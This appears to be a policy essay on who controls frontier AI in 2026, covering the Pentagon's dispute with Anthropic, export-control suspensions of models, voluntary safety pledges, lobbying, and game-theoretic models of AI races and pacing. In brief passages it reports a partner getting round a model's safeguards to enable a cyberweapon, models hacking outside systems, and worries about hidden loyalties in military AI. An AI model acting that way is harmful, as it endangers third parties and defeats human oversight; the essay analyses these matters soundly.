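| Dependence | The government needs a company for an essential function | Officials can't stop using a product when they want to, or they make concessions to keep it |

Capture and dependence give companies power over the government, while coercion gives the government power over companies. Favouritism can do either, depending on whether the company or the official wanted the favour. A government can also bully one developer while favouring a rival. In ordinary regulation, by contrast, officials apply a published rule to every company it covers, and a company that disagrees can challenge it in court.

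### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

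On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, even though the supply chain label would treat the company as too dangerous to use.

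Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, allowing six months for those that needed time to replace it. Hegseth added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power and also hold Pentagon contracts, so the order as written could have cut off that supply.

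Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on almost every claim. The Pentagon had said that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. An email from Under Secretary Emil Michael also undermined the Pentagon's case. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic about a new draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them, though the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

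A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, under a broader law from 2018. That law covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and two of the three judges held that this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch. But the majority reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on models that are never updated. The majority also found no retaliation, because in its view the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

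Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, similarly argues in its commentary *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that a law against sabotage has become a way to pressure suppliers that state their terms openly.

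The label under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

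This was coercion by the sign given above, because a ban on contractors' unrelated business goes far beyond buying from another supplier. Anthropic did not give way, and it won a judgment against the government six months later. But other developers could see the consequences of refusing.

It is harder to judge whether it was also favouritism. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. The Pentagon showed favouritism if it gave OpenAI safeguards it had refused Anthropic, but not if it chose OpenAI for accepting terms that Anthropic wouldn't. Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", but that is a competitor's opinion, and only a comparison of the full contracts would settle the question.

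The government also turned out to depend somewhat on Anthropic. Trump had written of its technology, "We don't need it", and NASA ended at least some of its access to Claude around the start of March. By mid-April, according to news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency were deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Anthropic's lead in this one field had brought agencies back within about seven weeks.

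Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which limits its dependence on any one of them. The Pentagon would depend on the companies much more if they all refused the same use. They have not done so, although employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### From a voluntary review to licensing in practice

In the spring, some officials compared their plans for overseeing frontier models to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). He signed a narrower order on 2 June.

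That sequence is weak evidence of capture. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that both the May draft and the June order ruled out compulsory licensing, so the calls cannot have removed it. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that the June order gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developers would also help to choose those partners.

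Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could stop a model anyway. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

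The legal basis was probably the rules that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. The department has often used such letters to block chip sales to China, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department doesn't publish them.

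Applying these rules to a chatbot stretched them. People who use Claude over the internet never receive the model's parameters, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that stays on American servers. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to such use. Commerce might have had a better case for restricting answers that could help someone build a cyberweapon. But that argument would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.

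Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about these vulnerabilities and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, shared them. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with similar abilities.

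If Anthropic was right, the government treated similar cases differently. Hegseth's public delight at the order made it easier to believe this was a vendetta. If Sacks was right, leaving Fable online would have been reckless. The public couldn't tell who was right because the government did not publish the order or its reasons. The restrictions lasted 19 days, until 1 July.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked for the limited release. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a general release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing.

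An informal licence can delay a product as long as a formal one, but it is harder to challenge. Under most licensing laws, a regulator has to make a decision, give reasons and defend them if the company appeals. OpenAI had received only a request, so it had no decision to appeal against. The government also needs to punish only one company for the others to understand the risk of refusing. But OpenAI may have agreed because it thought the precaution was sensible.

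The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but kept it secret, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release details. This secrecy makes favouritism very hard to detect. For example, the Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to the best models before an election and denying it to the Democrats, though it offers no evidence that this has happened.

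### Self-regulation and the Federal Trade Commission

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The companies also promise internal controls to monitor what their models can do (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

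The pact is voluntary and refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but a constitution normally gives someone the power to enforce it. The promise of board oversight from Meta, Google and xAI is also weak, because their founders' votes decide who sits on the board.

Self-regulation has some advantages, because companies can revise a one-page pledge as quickly as the technology changes and officials can't easily use it to punish a critic. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the pledge a positive step in many ways. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking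 outside systems. A pledge that relies on internal controls depends on executives acting on such warnings.

The pact gave the companies a form of oversight that most industries would welcome. That alone does not show that they had captured the government, because Trump had opposed strict AI regulation since the 2024 campaign and may have needed little persuading.

A company that breaks a voluntary promise to its customers can still face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and, according to Axios, said that people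 at other AI companies had received similar demands.

Of the American actions on record for 2026, these inquiries come closest to ordinary regulation. The law is public, it applies to businesses generally, and a company can contest the commission's demands in court. But an investigation can also be a form of pressure, since it costs the company money even if it finds no wrongdoing. Anthropic said this investigation might change how it designs its models. Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in 2025, removing the people most likely to object if the commission singled out a company he disliked.

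### What AI companies spend on politics

AI companies and their executives also spend money to influence who writes the rules. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It opposes separate AI laws in each state and said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

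Leading the Future's 2025 fundraising was equal to about 1.4% of the cost of the 2022 midterm elections for Congress, which was about $8.9 billion. The money can have an outsized effect if a committee spends it on a few close primaries. Legislators who see a colleague lose after sponsoring an AI bill may decide to work on something else.

Direct lobbying costs much less. Federal disclosures show that in 2024 Meta spent $24.4 million, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta's total includes lobbying on many subjects besides AI. OpenAI spent nearly seven times as much as it had in 2023.

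Political spending shows what companies want, but it doesn't prove that they get it. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. The administration still asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, though OpenAI's Pentagon contract could be a sign of favouritism. The companies are also funding opposite sides of the regulation debate, which makes it harder for the industry to capture Congress as a bloc.

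### "Beating China" as an argument against regulation

Companies can also argue against regulation by saying it would help China. Politicians in both parties accept the premise that America is in a race with China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in AI, the Democrat Maria Cantwell agreed that she wanted to win, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) concludes that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulating AI.

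The argument works only if China is racing towards the same goal, the proposed rule would slow American developers enough to matter, and falling behind would do more harm than the rule would prevent.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has questioned the race narrative in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues cite it alongside *When the chips are down* (April 2026), which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with Liu, Snell and Hashim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage saying that the stronger versions of the narrative come almost entirely from the West, and that many of their prominent promoters stand to gain from investment or lighter rules. The passage describes the actual race to artificial general intelligence as mainly between American companies.

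The American government hasn't always behaved as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips, which are used for advanced AI, to China under certain conditions. They also warn that the race narrative could become true, because China may feel compelled to race if the narrative is widely believed.

An argument can be correct even if some people benefit from it. Chinese companies can compete with American ones without sharing the same ultimate goal. Moonshot's best open-weight model was only 64 days behind the closed models when its weights came out, and a 30-day review before release would use up almost half of that lead. But the review would delay customers more than the developer, which could keep using the model to build the next one. Limits on training or internal use would be a more serious handicap.

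The administration has also applied its concern about falling behind selectively. Trump had promised to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI, yet the government took two of the most capable American models offline for 19 days. Rozenshtein warns that lasting restrictions on foreign employees would make it very difficult for American developers to keep the researchers they depend on. Fear of China has done more to prevent general rules from Congress than to restrain officials' decisions about individual companies. That shifts power from legislators towards the president and the companies.

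### China and the European Union

In China, the state has much more direct authority over private developers. Since 2023, companies offering the public generative AI that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Chinese officials have also acted against businesses that seemed too independent. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial company, ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. The listing was due to raise about $37 billion. A Chinese AI developer would be very unlikely to win a judgment against its defence ministry, as Anthropic did against the US defence department in California.

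Control of this kind doesn't necessarily protect the public, because a government with complete authority over AI companies can still let them do almost anything that serves its own goals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes Beijing as similarly willing to sacrifice regulation for speed.

The European Union comes closer to ordinary regulation. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, though the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

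The EU's weakness is that it hosts few developers near the frontier apart from Mistral. A foreign company that dislikes the rules can release its models late in Europe or not at all. The US government can also cut Europeans off, as it did with the June export controls, in which no European official had a say. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company's dispute with the Pentagon "could not take this shape" in Europe. The EU has no defence secretary who buys for all its armies, and the AI Act leaves military AI to national governments.

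### Which way does control run?

In the United States, officials could overrule AI companies whenever they chose to in 2026. They delayed or removed the newest models of two leading developers and excluded one of those developers from military systems, which a government controlled by AI companies would not do. But officials left everyday responsibility for safety with the companies, so the public got no enforceable general rules and little say in when officials intervened.

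There is a good national-security case for giving officials power over AI companies. If a supplier can decide which lawful operations its product supports, an unelected executive gains influence over military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects when a company sells the armed forces something essential and keeps control over its lawful uses.

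Officials may also need to act quickly and secretly. If attackers can turn a model into a cyberweapon, a public hearing could come too late, and publishing the evidence could show others how to do it. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's label after weighing the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing military supplies during a war.

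Some critics of how the administration used these powers still think the government needs similar ones. In an essay shortly before the export controls, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict models temporarily, subject to court review. They disagree with the administration mainly about the conditions for using such powers.

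The security argument supports changing suppliers and stopping a dangerous model, but not forbidding a contractor to use Claude for its own payroll, because that ban protects no military system. The argument also relies heavily on the word "lawful". Anthropic argued that a surveillance use could be legal simply because Congress had never considered what AI makes possible. The officials who want to use the technology also often make the initial decision about whether the law allows it.

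Discretionary power can concentrate power even if officials rarely use it. If a president can delay any model without giving a reason, every developer has an incentive to stay on good terms with the president. A company might drop a restriction on surveillance or stay out of an election. The president would gain influence over the companies without nationalising them or buying shares, and those that cooperated could expect better treatment than their rivals. Coercion could then develop into alignment between the state and the companies, with neither side having much reason to check the other.

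The race makes companies easier for governments to pressure. A 19-day suspension is a nuisance for a company with a secure market, but it does much more harm to one whose rivals are a few months behind and whose customers can switch. A company that resists alone loses ground to those that comply. If all the leading developers refused together, officials could not replace them, but competitors have little reason to help one another, and an agreement among them might raise antitrust objections.

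Anthropic's two restrictions covered uses that would be especially valuable to someone trying to take control of a country. A private company can't be relied on to maintain such limits, since it can change its policy or lose the contract to a less scrupulous rival. But if suppliers learn that they can't set limits at all, they will stop refusing such uses before Congress or the courts have created another check. A later president would then face no refusals from suppliers and would have more capable AI.

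## Would a slower or centralised race leave power less concentrated?

Slowing the race, or merging the competitors into one project, might ease the pressure on companies to give in to officials and on armies to rush AI into use. Whether it would also spread power depends on how it is done. If the leaders wait while others catch up, their lead shrinks, but a single project would have no rivals to check it.

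### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

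A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI. Here e is the level of enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners. At μ = 1, the weakest possible team can draw level with the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes all of them.

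Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues show that each team then chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en) = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If a team lowered its safety from 0.50 to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise by about one percentage point. Because a win is worth 0.5 to it, its expected payoff would rise by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now be one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, lowering its expected payoff by the same amount. The two effects cancel, so neither team has a reason to change.

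Their formulas for other cases give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, so does more information, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners.

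The result about the number of teams has an exception. Extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting an industry among more firms raises the risk. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when more firms share the same total, more of it goes to speed. They find that if the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Consolidation improves welfare in some of the situations they study.

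### Counting the winner's power

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, each team's payoff depends only on whether there is a disaster and which team wins. A team that wins with a safe AI gets the full payoff even if that AI answers to one unaccountable executive. If avoiding disaster is all that matters, the best number of teams is one, because a team with no rivals has no reason to skip precautions.

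An invented example shows how the ranking can change when the winner's power counts as a harm. In it, μ is 1.8, enmity is 1, and no developer knows any developer's capability, including its own. The example also assumes that a safe AI still leads to a tyranny as bad as a disaster 30% of the time with one developer, 10% with two, and 5% with three.

| Teams | Chance that the AI is safe | Chance that a safe AI doesn't lead to tyranny | Chance of a good outcome |
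|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 3 | 60% | 95% | 57% |

Two teams are best overall, even though one team is safest. But this result depends on how much racing reduces safety. At μ = 1, the two-team race is safe only half the time, so its chance of a good outcome falls to 45% and a single developer does much better. Someone who thinks racing makes AI only slightly less safe should therefore be much warier of a monopoly than someone who thinks racing is close to suicidal.

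The example also assumes that the losing teams stay strong enough to restrain the winner. If the first powerful AI leaves everyone else helpless, the number of teams that started the race hardly matters.

The model represents fear of a rival's power as enmity. The more each team dreads what the other would do with a powerful AI, the more risk it will take to build one first. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but people have felt that way before. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Warnings that a rival will become a tyrant can therefore make a race more dangerous, even when they are true.

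### An experiment with human players

Real people may not calculate like the teams in a model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game online. Each pair of players acted as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

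A winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect 61 each when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 7 when it was 90%. Even when the maximum risk was 90%, a player whose rival always chose Safe could expect about 99 points instead of 59 by choosing Unsafe just once, at a 10% risk, which was enough to win the race.

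Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% and when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%. A player's general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played. The best predictor was the opponent's last choice. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so roughly doubled.

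The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. That result was barely statistically significant, and no longer significant when the researchers left out how each player had started. In simpler versions, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han describe all these analyses as exploratory because they turned to them after their planned tests found nothing.

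The experiment also can't show how much danger racing adds, because every player had a rival. Measuring that would require a comparison group who played alone or had less to gain from winning. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% of the other groups. The difference between 64% and 56% may therefore not be due to the risk alone.

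Companies could be more or less reckless than these players. They have more reason to gamble, because much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on outsiders, whereas a player's setback hurt nobody else. But they also have lawyers, regulators and a reputation to protect, and they take longer to decide than the players, who had two minutes. The finding most likely to apply to companies is that people match a rival's recklessness. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models follow more extreme policies than people in the same game, which would matter if companies let AI help run their development.

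### Why a close race is less safe

The race model also shows why safety and a balance of power pull against each other. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the strongest team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the strongest team chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. That is what winning would then be worth to the runner-up, whereas losing is worth (1 − e)s. It therefore stays back as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, which means that the leader can afford a safety level of:

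s = Δ/e

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first. If each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, a winner with a capability lead of 0.8 has an 80% chance of building a safe AI, and a winner with a lead of 0.1 has a 10% chance. A larger lead gives the winner more time for precautions, but it also leaves rivals less able to check the winner. More teams make a close finish more likely. When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

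Cotra runs into the same problem when looking for ways to stop one company from overpowering a government. One idea is to keep several companies evenly matched. Cotra objects that a tighter race leaves less slack for making AI safe, and that such a balance would be hard to arrange.

A leader could in principle reduce both dangers by using its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 case for an American lead, in which he hoped that the United States would "cash in" part of its lead in this way. But the developers that can most easily do this are the ones that will still dominate afterwards. If a developer that is three months ahead takes three months for precautions, it gives up its whole lead, whereas one that is a year ahead can do the same and still be nine months ahead.

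Under the formula, a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety if enmity is only 0.1. A close race therefore need not be dangerous if the developers could accept each other's success, and trust between rivals may do more good than a larger lead for either of them.

### Merging the competitors into one project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a centralised project might come about, with the United States, its allies and private companies training frontier models together. Belfield thinks such a project could be safer, more secure, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one led by a technology giant or a single state.

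Governments would begin by requiring companies to assess the risks of the largest training runs before starting them, and might eventually require government approval too. An international agency would monitor compliance, and only countries that followed the rules could import the most advanced chips. The allies would then start a pilot project, expand it in stages and merge the remaining projects into it before making agreements with adversaries.

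Chips make this plan enforceable. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A few governments could therefore deny a developer what it needs.

Belfield also expected cost to push companies towards a joint project. By 2030 the largest training run might need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could raise. That argument looks weaker now that Anthropic alone has commitments of roughly $900 billion. Companies that can raise such sums would probably join a public project only if governments made them.

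The gain in safety may also be smaller than the model suggests. A project that excluded China would still leave two competitors, perhaps more hostile ones. In the table above, going from five teams with an enmity of 0.5 to two teams with an enmity of 1 lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 50% if no team knows any team's capability, even its own. It makes almost no difference if every team knows the capabilities of all the teams.

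The features that would make the project safe would also concentrate power. Tight security would prevent theft, but also the job changes and published results that have helped rivals keep up. Control of chip exports would let the members cut off a reckless developer, but also a country that had only displeased them. And if only one project trained frontier models, an army could not use another supplier's AI to check its own for hidden loyalties.

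Rendall and colleagues cite Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), which argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win partly because superintelligence could enable lasting totalitarian rule. Rendall and colleagues find that fear reasonable but warn that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. Their objection is hard to answer, because the case for racing depends on superintelligence being able to give one country a lasting advantage over another. An AI that powerful could presumably also help a president against Congress and the courts.

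A private company can refuse a government demand and sue, as Anthropic did, although defenders of a national project can point out that officials can already stop or delay a company's models. If the government ran the only project, the people building the AI would be its own staff or contractors, with no competing business to fall back on.

Including allies would help, since each government could object to what the others wanted. That protection would be weak if the data centres were all in one country, because its government could take them over in a crisis. Countries considered international control of atomic energy in the 1940s but never agreed on it, and Rendall and colleagues expect some of the same obstacles here.

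### Holding back without a single project

Rendall and colleagues would rather see countries cooperate on safety than merge their projects. They take several arguments from an earlier paper by two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against Racing to AGI* (2025). Racing takes time and money away from safety research and speeds up the automation of warfare. It also encourages secrecy, which matters a great deal for the distribution of power because the public can't object to decisions it doesn't know about. Espionage might also wipe out the winner's lead soon after it took those risks.

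Their main proposal is to share whatever makes AI safer, even with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share safety methods.

Sharing safety techniques would ease the conflict between safety and a balance of power, because it makes the leader's AI safer without requiring a bigger lead. But it would do little to reduce concentration directly, because a technique that makes AI reliably obey its owner is as useful to a dictator as to anyone else.

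A long ban on frontier development would stop any company from pulling further ahead, but somebody would have to enforce it. At first, inspectors could focus on a few huge data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Inspectors would then have to monitor far more computers, which would make the body that employed them powerful too.

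### The proposals to pace the frontier

The leading companies say they are willing to slow down too. After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two companies that care only about profit would do this without a government making them. In their model, each company chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Once the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits.

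Let α measure how much a company's own progress raises its profit, β how much its rival's progress lowers it, and λ roughly how often disaster would strike if both raced. The outcome then depends on two thresholds:

| Risk from racing | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two thresholds | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, since racing no longer holds |

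With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research sped up to g = 0.9, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research would therefore make AI safer and also make companies hold back in response to much smaller dangers.

In the middle range, both companies would be better off if both paced, but neither wants to go first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only 1.5% less than it would by racing on, but that is enough to keep the race going.

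In the version of pacing that Fudenberg and Koh study most closely, the leader waits while the follower keeps racing, until the two are level. If real companies did the same, pacing would reduce the leader's advantage over its closest rival. The model includes only two companies, though, so it can't show what would happen to the rest of the industry.

Unreleased models make a pacing arrangement harder to keep, because a company that can develop in secret for months can build a large lead before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing may hold in that case only if the delay before the rival responds is short or the risk is high enough to deter cheating by itself. This supports Amodei's idea of placing outside evaluators inside each developer.

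This result need not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous, because their teams choose a level of safety once and can't respond to each other afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can keep adjusting, so each can promise to hold back for as long as it sees the other doing so.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, supports continued development but calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also argues that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that the labs would agree on the limits and have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

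Amodei has proposed limiting the pace of development, while OpenAI would limit how capable AI gets at each stage. The choice could greatly affect who ends up with power. Suppose one company is at level 100, another is at 94, and both gain a level a month. If a speed limit halves their pace, they stay six levels apart, and the follower needs twelve months instead of six to reach the leader's present position. If capability is instead capped at 102, the leader stops after two months and the follower catches up six months later.

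Either kind of limit would give public institutions more time, but only the ceiling would narrow the gap, at least until somebody raised it. A leader held at the ceiling could keep buying chips and testing ideas, then jump ahead once the ceiling rose.

A ceiling also needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A score of ten means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. The measure is simple, but a company can train a model to use tools or carry out long projects without making it much better at predicting text. The company could then stay within the limit while its AI became far more useful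 for research or hacking.

### Would agreed limits protect the public or the leaders?

A slower or centralised race could leave power either less or more concentrated. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. An agreement to stop outspending one another would save those companies a lot of money. If newcomers could still enter, the lower cost of competing would leave room for more firms. But if the agreement also required safeguards that only a very large company could afford, the leaders would keep both the savings and the market.

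Requiring safeguards before each step could also create a new kind of lead, because the first company to qualify would have the next level of AI to itself until a second qualified. If the companies judged one another's safeguards, the leaders could hold back a challenger by finding fault with its safeguards.

It also matters whether the limits cover models that companies use internally. If they don't, the public would be safer from misuse, but developers could keep building a private lead over everyone else.

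Competition law is an obstacle to any private deal. In the United States, competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce, and a safety motive is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which it said would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that a group of competitors can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

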